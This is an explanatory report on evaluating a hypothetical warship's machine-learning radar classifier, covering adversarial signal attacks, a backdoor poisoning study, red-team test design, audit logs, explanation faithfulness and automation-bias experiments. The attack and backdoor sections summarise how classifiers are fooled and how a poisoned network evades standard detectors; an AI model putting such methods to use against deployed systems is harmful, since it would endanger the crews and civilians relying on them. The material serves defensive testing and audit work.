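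In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on neural networks that tell apart ten LoRa radios (small low-power transmitters) by their hardware flaws. When the attacker knew the network and its training data, a change with a thousandth of the signal's power cut accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 percent. Noise of the same power barely affected accuracy. Making the network name one particular radio was harder. The attacker succeeded with 21 percent of signals at that power, and needed about a third of the signal's power to reach 99 percent.

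They then withheld most of this knowledge from the attacker. The attacker had to use a network of a different design, trained on ten other radios, and had to detect each transmission before adding the same fixed change to it. The change had about a sixtieth of the signal's power but still caused errors on 81.7 percent of signals. In another test, the attack succeeded about as often in January 2023 as it had the previous August.

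All the attacks took place in software, even in the "practical" tests. The signals were real recordings, made two metres from the radios, but Ma and colleagues added the changes to the processed picture of each signal that enters the network. An enemy would have to transmit a radio wave, and the study didn't show that any wave would produce the same changes after passing through the air and the receiver. It also didn't test any defences.

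In *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, Yuan and Sahay (2025) study a problem closer to the frigate's, in which a transmitter alters its signal to hide its identity from an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper had to decide whether recorded Wi-Fi signals came from one of five trusted radios or from one of 25 others. The transmitter designed its changes against the intended receiver's network, which resembled the eavesdropper's to varying degrees, and Yuan and Sahay again added them in software. The eavesdropper's accuracy fell from about 88 percent to between 20 and 30 percent at worst.

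Their defence was to classify a picture of how the signal's frequencies vary over time. The changes mostly affected the highest and lowest frequencies, while the network relied on the middle ones. Accuracy then stayed near 80 percent when the two networks had different designs, and fell to about 60 percent when they had the same design. Trusted radios sent 62 percent of the training signals, so if the test signals had a similar mix, always answering "trusted" would also have been about 60 percent accurate.

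Yuan and Sahay then let the transmitter design its changes with full knowledge of the defence. The eavesdropper's accuracy dropped again, and fell further as the changes grew stronger, so the defence had worked only while the transmitter didn't know about it.

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers include attacked signals in the training data. It tends to work best against the attacks included in that data. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) tried to improve it by training the network on many attacks in turn, so that it learns to adjust quickly to a new one. Their networks recognised seven types of modulation in simulated signals, and the attacker had no access to the networks. They trained on one public collection of signals and tested on a harder one.

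| Training before use | Wrong answers under attack | Wrong answers after adapting to the new collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 77.1% |
| Ordinary signals | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary and attacked signals | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| Rehearsal of many attacks | 53.6% | 39.1% |

For the last column, the networks received ten labelled signals of each type from the new collection, along with unlabelled ones. Rehearsal clearly helped, but the best network was still wrong on about two signals in five. Owfi and colleagues gave no error rate for the new collection without an attack, so the number of those errors caused by the attack is unknown.

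The "unseen" attacks in the test also used methods that had appeared in training. Owfi and colleagues combined five attack methods with 11 stand-in networks, which made 55 combinations, and reserved five of these for the test. Each method belonged to 11 combinations, so reserving five could not keep any method out of training. The test therefore did not cover a sixth method, which an enemy might use.

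### Corrupted training data

An opponent can also corrupt the model's training data long before the battle. Crude corruption lowers accuracy everywhere, so testers will probably notice it. A backdoor is more dangerous because the model behaves normally until a signal contains a particular feature, called a trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026) simulated an attack in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, adding a trigger to 5 percent of the training signals and relabelling them. The trained network then gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 95 percent of signals that contained the trigger. On other signals, its accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of an uncorrupted network's.

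Three standard detection methods failed to find the backdoor. One flags any type of signal with an anomaly score above 2, and no type scored above 1.13. A good score on an independent test set wouldn't have revealed the backdoor either, unless the set happened to contain the trigger. Once the model was in service, the backdoor might show up as a run of errors with the same wrong label, but by then an enemy would be using it.

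The experiment assumes an attacker who can change both the signals and their labels. An enemy controls what its own radars transmit in peacetime, when a navy makes most of its recordings, but to change the labels it would need access to the collection or a way to mislead the analysts. Tracing recordings and labels to their sources therefore protects better than testing the finished model, though neither is certain to catch a careful attacker.

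### What an enemy would have to know

Most of these experiments favor the attacker, who has the model or a good stand-in for it and whose changes to the signal reach the classifier intact. In real transmissions, echoes and fading distort those changes before they reach the receiver. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reports that a change designed for one receiver didn't work on another because their radio channels differed. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), which deals with learned communication systems, says that fading may greatly weaken an attack and that earlier studies neglected the path from attacker to receiver.

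Attacks on radar face further obstacles. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (October 2026) explains that attacks on software for recognising radar jamming tend to work poorly on other models because they fit the one they were designed on too closely. Attacks designed purely in software also ignore the physical electronics and strict timing steps through which real radars process signals.

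These are good reasons to doubt that an 80 or 90 percent success rate in software would carry over to a battle. But the threat is still real, because researchers are working on each obstacle. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* proposes an attack designed around the radar's physical limits. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks* describes a single change that fooled several receivers at once, although designing it required accounting for all their channels.

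Some evidence also comes from real transmissions. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues, with funding from the US Navy, sent altered signals from one radio to another and had a network identify their modulation. The attack still worked. When the distance between the radios increased from 4 to 16 feet, the received power fell about fifteenfold, but accuracy changed by less than 1 percent for both altered and unaltered signals. The attack lost only some of its effect when a separate transmitter sent the alteration without synchronising it with the signal.

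Passing through the air doesn't necessarily erase these changes. But the radios were only 16 feet apart, a cable synchronized their clocks, and Sandler and colleagues designed the changes on the same classifier they attacked. Changes tailored to a single signal take too long to compute for live use. The practical alternative is a general-purpose change that works on many signals, but enough added noise eliminated its effect in simulation. Such changes also pushed the classifier's answers towards a few types, so an attacker could cause misclassification but seldom choose the result.

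It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that an enemy could keep the *Merrow* from recognizing a missile seeker in this way. Jamming and imitation don't require a copy of the model, so a navy with limited time on a test range should start with those. It can try small changes to the signal in software first, then transmit the ones that mislead the model most.

### Running the test

Before the test, the evaluator writes down what the opponent is assumed to know and how much power it has. The evaluator should state this power as a ratio to the genuine signal's power at the receiver's antenna, because a jammer twice as far away needs about four times the transmit power to have the same effect. If an emitter alters its own signal, the ratio stays the same at any distance because the alteration and the signal weaken together.

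A red team then plays the opponent. It should be separate from the developer, who will tend to test the attacks the defences were built to stop. It also needs several rounds to see how the tool responds and adjust its attacks, because replaying a fixed set of recorded attacks doesn't test the tool against an opponent who learns.

For the *Merrow*, the results might look like this.

| What the red team has (illustrative) | Threats missed, average of all attacks | Worst attack | Worst attack after a new defence | Worst attack once the red team has studied the defence |
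|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | 12% | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| A similar receiver and its own recordings | 20% | 45% | 18% | 38% |
| A copy of the tool | 33% | 85% | 25% | 80% |

The ship's task statement allows the tool to miss 20 percent of threats under jamming. Without the defence, the tool meets that limit only against an opponent with public information, although the average for an opponent with a similar receiver is also 20 percent. A navy that tested the defence only once would conclude that it made the tool good enough against an opponent with a similar receiver too, but the retest shows that it doesn't. If the enemy captures a receiver, a command should assume that the last row applies from then on.

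A defence can also make the tool miss more threats when nobody is attacking. Suppose this defence raises the miss rate in ordinary conditions from 5 to 7 percent but lowers the worst-case miss rate against the second opponent from 45 to 38 percent. It then reduces the total number of missed threats only if more than 22 percent of threats use that opponent's attack. Testers should therefore repeat the ordinary tests as well as the attacks.

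Even the "worst attack" figure can be too low. If two attacks each hide 30 percent of threats, but different ones, an enemy who can pick the right attack for each signal will hide 60 percent. The figure can also be too high, because one of many attacks may rank worst partly by chance. The team should repeat that attack on new signals before reporting the figure.

A red team that finds no weaknesses hasn't shown that the tool is safe. The 1 percent bound from 299 error-free trials doesn't apply to 299 failed attacks, because the enemy's next attack isn't a random draw from the red team's list. The red team may lack the enemy's equipment or time, or may not think of the enemy's best idea. A navy may also be unwilling to transmit its cleverest deceptions on an open range, where others can record them.

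Certified defences offer firmer assurance against attacks that make small changes to a signal. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* describes one based on randomised smoothing, in which the software adds different random noise to many copies of a signal, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, there is a mathematical guarantee, with high confidence, that no change below a certain power can overturn it. A tester can compare that power with the power the opponent is assumed to have. The guarantee does not cover a decoy that transmits a full-strength copy of a signal.

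## Keeping the records and access that an audit needs

A red team knows which signal it transmitted, so it can see at once when the tool mislabels it. A crew at sea can't check labels this way and may learn of a wrong one days later or never. An examiner then has only what the ship recorded and what the navy and the supplier make available.

Suppose at 02:14 the *Merrow*'s tool labels a signal on bearing 310 as a coastal radar, with 99 percent confidence. It sounds no alarm, and the officer does nothing. Two days later, aerial photographs show that a missile boat was on that bearing, and analysts suspect it was testing its seeker. The fault could lie in the receiver, the pulse sorter, an old threat library, the model or the display. Or the enemy may have imitated the coastal radar so well that no one could have noticed. An examiner needs a different record to check each possibility.

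### The minimum log

| Question | What the ship records | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals came in? | Raw samples or pulse measurements, receiver settings, the ship's position and its own transmissions | Whether the model received a clean signal or one that the ship's own radar had distorted |
| Which software ran? | A hash of the model, the threat library and the settings file | Whether the ship had loaded last month's library |
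| What did the tool report? | The time, the pulses it grouped together, and its scores for all 40 types and "unknown" | Whether the last 1 percent went to a missile seeker, just under the alarm threshold, or to a ferry |
| What did the operator see? | The contents of the screen, including filters and muted alarms | Whether the label ever reached the officer |
| What did the operator do? | Every acknowledgement, override and command, with its time | Whether the officer accepted the label or never looked at it |
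| What is missing? | Restarts, dropped data and gaps in recording | Whether an empty hour means a quiet sea or a dead recorder |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, so a hash identifies what ran more reliably than a version number, which a person types in.

The log has to include signals that raised no alarm, because a log of alarms alone would leave out the threats the tool missed. Even so, if the tool writes a one-kilobyte entry every second for each of 150 emitters, the log grows by only about half a gigabyte an hour. The 41 scores in each entry take 164 bytes at 4 bytes each, so a kilobyte leaves ample room for the rest.

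An examiner must also be able to trust the log. If the receiver's and display's clocks differ by a second, nobody can tell whether an alarm met the two-second limit. Anyone who can edit the log can delete the record of a mistake. A common safeguard is to include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one. Somebody with full control of the recorder could still recalculate all the hashes, so the ship should send its latest hash ashore whenever it is free to transmit.

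Porter and colleagues recommend designing this recording into a system from the start. In their "built-in infrastructure for recording data", the system records its own behaviour, and a secure pipeline collects and distributes the records. Testers could then learn from exercises and real missions, which were previously closed to them.

### How much a ship can store

Raw signals take up far more space than the log. A digital receiver describes a radio wave with complex samples, which are pairs of numbers that capture its strength and phase. At 2 bytes per number, recording 125 million samples a second takes 500 megabytes a second, or 1.8 terabytes an hour, and covers at most 125 megahertz of spectrum. Recording the full 2 to 18 gigahertz that the *Merrow*'s tool covers would take 128 times as much space, or 230 terabytes an hour.

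Keeping a short summary of each pulse takes less storage. At 32 bytes per summary, a million pulses a second produce 115 gigabytes an hour. At the *Merrow*'s limit of 500,000 pulses a second, a 30-day patrol would produce about 41 terabytes, which a ship could carry.

But the summaries may omit what the model responded to. Thirty-two bytes can hold a pulse's frequency, width, arrival time, bearing and strength, but not the shape of its waveform. An examiner can rerun the model on the summaries if it uses only those measurements, but if it uses raw samples, the examiner can establish that a pulse arrived but not why the model misread it. The summaries also omit pulses that the detector missed.

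A navy can therefore keep some of the raw samples as well, or keep enough to run the software again.

| Method | Cost on the *Merrow* (illustrative) | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling buffer: record everything and overwrite the oldest data | 3.8 terabytes for the last 60 seconds of all 128 slices | Any error that comes to light later than that |
| Recording on trigger: save ten seconds of one slice around each alarm | 196 gigabytes in a calm four-hour watch, 535 under jamming | Threats that raised no alarm |
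| Replay: run saved inputs through the same software again | The saved inputs and a copy of every software version | Whatever depended on inputs that nobody saved |

Recording on trigger also needs a small rolling buffer, because the useful seconds include those before the alarm.

Neither kind of raw recording would have preserved the signal on bearing 310. The buffer would have overwritten it after a minute, and there was no alarm to trigger a save. The navy can add triggers, such as an "unknown" label, a disagreement between the model and the threat library, a conflicting reading from another sensor, or a button for the operator. These triggers may still miss a high-confidence mistake that nobody questions.

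The ship could also save a random one in 50 of the signals that raise no alarm, which would take about 96 gigabytes per calm watch. This would give analysts a fair sample of what the tool ignores, but few missed threats. The tool misses one threat every two calm watches on average, so the ship would record one of them about every 100 watches. Sampling more heavily among signals that scored just below the alarm threshold would work better, though it might also miss the signal on bearing 310, which the tool misclassified with high confidence.

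Replay lets an examiner test whether a newer version would have made the same mistake. It works only if the navy has kept the exact model, library and settings, along with any random numbers the software used and the emitters it was already tracking. If the tool learns at sea, the ship must save the model after every update. Small rounding differences between processors can also change the result when a score lies right at the threshold. Replay can't show everything that would have happened with different software, which might have tuned the receiver to a band the ship didn't record.

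### A command platform without logs

The US Army found that its prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data, lacked logs that would have been easy to keep. The finding concerned the security of a command platform, not a signal classifier, but a classifier's warnings may reach a commander through such a platform. An auditor can't tell from the classifier's own log who saw them there.

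Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with partners including Microsoft and the data company Palantir. The company said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, the memo said any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did.

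The platform also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't checked for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without being detected.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which did not address the memo's complaints about the rest of the system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce such weaknesses. In BNN Bloomberg's account, none of the three disputed that the prototype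 lacked logs in September.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer, the part that moves and organises data, with the software companies Palantir and Raft as partners. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) says the decision drew on ten months of feedback from two divisions. One exercise in May included cyber and electromagnetic attacks based on real threats. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that the award came under an agreement worth up to $20 billion over ten years, but that officials gave no figure for the data layer.

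The award shows that the Army was satisfied enough to go ahead. It is weak evidence that the logs now work, because the announcement describes exercises and suppliers and doesn't mention access controls or logging. An auditor would want to pick an hour from the May exercise and ask for a list of everyone who opened a particular track in that hour. Nobody can recreate the logs missing from the early tests, even if logging works now.

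### Four sources of opacity

A complete log doesn't help an examiner who can't understand it or isn't allowed to open it. The obstacle can be the model's complexity, trade secrets, security classification or a lack of time, and fixing one of these usually does little to fix the others.

An examiner may have every weight of a complex model and still not know why it produced a particular label. Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that this is the greatest difficulty. A network may perform millions of operations to produce an answer, and they don't correspond to steps in human reasoning.

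One remedy is to build a model with a middle stage that people can read. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modulation classifier that works this way. One network turns the signal into a list of named physical properties, and another chooses the modulation from that list alone. In a radar version, an examiner could see that the tool had measured a pulse gap of 1,300 microseconds and check whether that was correct. But engineers have to choose the properties in advance, so the model may lose the fine details that a learned model was meant to capture.

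Another remedy is to fit a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to the complex model's answers. *Through a Glass, Darkly* warns that such a substitute is only an approximation and cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding".

Porter and colleagues report that suppliers' proprietary claims had already kept testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems worked. They want testers to have rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data that systems generate. A navy should put those rights in the contract before it buys, while it can still choose another supplier. If a supplier refuses to hand over the code, an examiner might still be allowed to run it on signals of their own choosing, but could not inspect how it reaches its decisions.

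Classified material needs an examiner who has clearance but doesn't answer to the programme. That examiner can publish an unclassified summary, though outsiders must take it largely on trust. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, extensive outside audits of military AI are unlikely, and some secrecy is reasonable because an enemy could use details of how a system works to corrupt its data.

Lack of time affects the crew more than the examiner. The *Merrow*'s tool has two seconds to raise an alarm. If an explanation method has to run the model 5,000 times at a millisecond each, the explanation arrives three seconds after the deadline, and somebody still has to read it. A faster computer would shorten only the calculation. It is better to test the tool and agree on rules before the voyage, and to keep a log for study afterwards.

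### Explaining one answer

Explanation methods address only the model's complexity. One such method, feature attribution, divides the credit for an answer among the parts of the input. Suppose the *Merrow*'s model gives a signal a 90 percent probability of coming from a missile seeker, compared with 10 percent for an average signal. The probability is 30 percent if the software keeps the signal's frequency but substitutes an average pulse gap, and 20 percent if it keeps the gap but substitutes an average frequency.

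The credit given to the frequency depends on which measurement is added first. Adding the frequency first raises the probability by 20 points, from 10 to 30. Adding it after the gap raises the probability by 70 points, from 20 to 90, so its average share is 45 points. By the same calculation, the gap's share is 35 points, and the two shares add up to the full 80-point difference. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on this averaging. An exact calculation needs four runs of the model for two measurements but 2⁵¹² runs for a signal described by 512 numbers, so in practice the software estimates the shares.

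LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of a signal, records the model's answers, and fits a weighted sum to them. The weights are the explanation. *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), a paper on mobile networks, gives a way to check how well the sum fits:

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*f* − *g*)² / Σ(*f* − *f̄*)²

where *f* is the model's answer for each altered copy, *g* is the weighted sum's answer, and *f̄* is the model's average answer. If the top total is 0.4 and the bottom one is 0.5, *R*² is only 0.2. The weights then describe little of what the model does, even near this one signal.

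A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have produced a different answer. For the signal on bearing 310, it might be that the model would have chosen the label "missile seeker" if the pulse gap had been 1,040 microseconds instead of 1,000. An examiner can check that by running the model on the altered signal. However, if the software can change every raw sample freely, the smallest change is likely to be an adversarial example, which reveals a weakness but gives no reason an engineer would recognise. The search should therefore allow only changes a real radar could make. Xiao and colleagues add that the search may need many runs of the model, which takes time and energy.

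Example-based explanation shows the training signals that the model treats as most similar to the new one. If the ten nearest to the signal on bearing 310 all came from one coastal radar in one recording session, the examiner would have good reason to recheck the training data. *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method for identifying individual radios. The model learns short characteristic patterns and shows which parts of a new signal match them. Each sample of the signal consists of two numbers, and on one dataset the model mostly matched patterns in only one of them, possibly because that was enough for an easy task. An examiner might therefore test the model on a harder task.

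Some newer models explain their answers in words. *Seeing Radio* (2026) adapts a model that handles both images and text to recognise modulation from pictures of signals. When asked for an explanation, the model correctly identified an FM signal and gave a sensible reason based on the signal's structure. An officer can easily read such a reason, but even a sensible one may have had no effect on the model's answer.

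### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. An explanation that depends on what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

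Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the score, changed as layers were made random, and so did maps from a method called GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were random, much like an edge detector, which highlights outlines without using a model. Two further methods still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had become random, although the maps had changed numerically. An examiner judging by eye could have accepted those maps as explanations of a network that no longer worked.

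The radar equivalent of an edge detector would be a method that highlights the strongest part of a pulse. Its maps would look convincing to most engineers but reveal nothing about the model. To detect this, an examiner can randomise the *Merrow*'s model and see whether the maps change. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

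Trudeau and Chowdhury (2025), in *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications*, examined a network that distinguished six nearly identical Wi-Fi radios with 99.7 percent accuracy. They masked parts of a signal and mapped how much each part affected the network's score. When they replaced part of a recording with weak noise, the map correctly highlighted the real signal and not the noise. When they used stronger noise, some of the network's internal features responded to it, and the researchers began to suspect that the network relied on signal power.

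They then gave pure noise the same power as one of the radios, and the network identified the noise as that radio. Adding a "noise" class to the training data reduced such errors to less than 1 percent. The network learned to recognise noise, but it may still use power to tell the radios apart. A naval tool that relied on power in this way could change an emitter's label as the emitter came closer.

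The first map alone would have reassured an examiner. Further maps suggested a possible fault, but confirming it took a deliberate change to the input. In the same experiment, a second network behaved differently and classified noise of any power as one particular class of Wi-Fi signal. An examiner therefore has to repeat such tests for each model.

Xiao and colleagues found that most explanation work on wireless systems still uses methods designed for images or language. They describe a general test of faithfulness, in which researchers mask or add noise to the parts of the input that an explanation highlights and check whether the model's output gets worse. In one study they cite, a second network learns how much noise each part of a signal can take before the first network's output gets worse. The first network depends on the parts that can take little noise.

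The result also depends on what replaces the masked parts. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (November 2026) covers computer network traffic rather than radio. It replaces the features that a method ranks highest with average values, then measures how closely the ranking matches the change in the model's score. A perfect match gives 1, and a negative result means features with larger attributions tended to have smaller effects.

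| Average faithfulness for neural networks | Standard method | Protocol-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

SHAP hardly changed, while LIME went from a weak match to none. Across all types of model, LIME's result changed sign in 5 of 12 comparisons. These figures are a good reason not to accept a method just because it is popular, but they don't establish that SHAP would work best on radar signals. Substituting an average pulse gap, as in the SHAP example above, may create a signal that no radar sends, and the model's output for that signal may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

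### Who needs an explanation?

Sullivan argues that the law of war makes explanations essential. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and take feasible precautions, including verifying the target. He says they would struggle to make an honest judgement about facts they don't know, or to verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection. He also objects that recent policy has moved away from requiring explanations. The US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI asks for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but not for explainable outputs.

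*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives several reasons to think soldiers can often do without explanations from AI systems. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and their users need to know only in what circumstances they work. If a system operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. If somebody is supervising, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read. Wood cites an image classifier whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its map for "transverse flute".

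He compares a good operator to a dog handler, who can't read the animal's mind but knows from long experience when it will misbehave. He worries that armed forces could treat explanations as a formality and put people who barely know a system in charge of it. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether explanations make crews trust a tool too much.

Sullivan is right that a commander needs grounds for an attack, but an explanation of the model may not provide the grounds the law requires. A faithful attribution map might show that the tool relied on the pulse gap, but not that the emitter belongs to a warship. A camera image or a reading from a second sensor would be better evidence that it does, even if the model remained opaque. Sullivan's argument is strongest when the tool's label is the only evidence. Then a commander who can wait should look for more evidence before firing.

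Wood's handler relies on long experience, which helps a crew predict mistakes in conditions like those they have already seen, but nobody aboard the *Merrow* has seen a seeker mode that the enemy has kept in reserve. After the first encounter, engineers will need to find out why the tool failed, and Wood agrees that explanations are valuable for that work. The engineers can do it only if the ship saved the signal and the supplier lets them run the model.

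## Setting how far crews and commanders rely on the output

Good records help an examiner after a mistake, but the *Merrow*'s officer on watch has only seconds to decide whether to act on the tool's label. Rather than leave that decision to each officer's temperament, a navy can measure how its officers respond when the tool is right and when it is wrong, and base its rules on the results.

### Trust, reliance and dependence

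Trust is the belief that a tool will help, reliance is acting on what it reports, and dependence is being unable to do the task without it. An officer can distrust a tool and still rely on it because nothing else aboard can sort 150 emitters at once.

Navies often measure trust because questionnaires are cheap, but the answers predict behaviour poorly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more, but trust accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in use. One sceptical participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A navy would want its officers to do the same when they have time.

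Reliance is easier to score, provided somebody knows the right answers:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two newer measures that require people to answer alone before they see the AI's advice. Relative self-reliance is how often someone who was right keeps that answer against wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is how often someone who was wrong switches to right advice. For example, an officer could label 100 drill signals "threat" or "harmless", seeing the tool's label after each answer and then choosing whether to change it.

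| Officer's answers (illustrative) | Tool right (80 signals) | Tool wrong (20 signals) |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, kept the answer | 60 | 6 |
| Right alone, switched to the tool's answer | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong alone, switched to the tool's answer | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong alone, kept the answer | 8 | 8 |

The officer accepts 14 of the 20 wrong labels, an over-reliance rate of 70 percent, and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 10 percent. But in 8 of those 14 cases the officer had already made the same mistake alone. Relative self-reliance is a better measure of the harm the tool's errors did, because it counts only the 12 cases where the officer was right alone and the tool was wrong. The officer kept the right answer in 6 of them. Overall, the officer was right 72 times alone and 78 times with the tool, and would have been right 80 times by accepting every label. A navy that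 logged only how often its officers agreed with the tool, 86 percent of the time here, could not work out any of these other figures.

The tool on the *Merrow* can sound an alarm for a harmless radar or fail to sound one for a threat. If the crew accepts the tool's output, the first mistake leads to an error of commission and the second to an error of omission. Drills should count the two separately, because the navy rates a missed threat as 50 times as serious as a false alarm.

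### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The respondents were members of the public, not soldiers.

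Each person practised on five pictures of aircraft, then had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten more aircraft was friendly or hostile. Part of every aircraft was hidden. In most rounds an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change the answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer in an estimated 20 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those who knew most. People who got every practice picture right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time.

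Horowitz and Kahn's curve shows how often people switched their answers after receiving advice, not automation bias, despite the paper's title. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so a switch could be a mistake or a correction. Still, the curve suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make a crew easier to sway than no course.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in about 8 percent of rounds and the civilians in about 18 percent. These estimates are adjusted for age, practice scores and other differences, and the ranges around them, 4 to 12 and 15 to 21 percent, don't overlap.

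This is encouraging and rare evidence from people in uniform. But the cadets were students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military training caused the difference. They also calculated these rates only from the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide. An officer whose receiver is being jammed has no such guide. Neither experiment tested how people respond when a tool gives no output, so the results cover only errors of commission.

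Claims about testing also influenced the cadets, who switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues view the cadets' response favourably. In the experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so a fleet whose officers respond this readily to such descriptions needs to make sure they are true.

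Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make under-reliance the bigger problem. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, so there was nothing to reject. It is based on 516 cadet rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524).

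Relying too little on a system can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Professional experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in 7 percent of the aided judgements, an expert whose first estimate had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

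### Do explanations and confidence figures help?

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to electronic warfare. It asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI, none of them recruited as soldiers, to audit 20 alerts about attacks on drones' wireless links. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about 6. One group saw only the software's verdict, a second also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

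| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but the chatbot group scored about 70 percent, the same as someone would have scored by accepting all 20 verdicts without reading anything. Users rated the chatbot slightly higher than the dashboard for trust and understanding, although they were worst at rejecting wrong verdicts when using it.

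Whether explanations are worth showing depends on *q*, the share of disagreements with the officer in which the tool is right. With the verdict alone, the officer ends up right in 0.35*q* + 0.57(1 − *q*) of disagreements, and with the dashboard in 0.50*q* + 0.29(1 − *q*). The dashboard therefore does better than the verdict alone when *q* is above about 65 percent, and the chatbot does better when *q* is above 78 percent. If the same averages held aboard the *Merrow*, explanations would help in calm conditions, when the tool is right in most disagreements, and do harm once jamming pushed *q* below those levels. The screen doesn't show *q*, so an officer couldn't read from it when that had happened.

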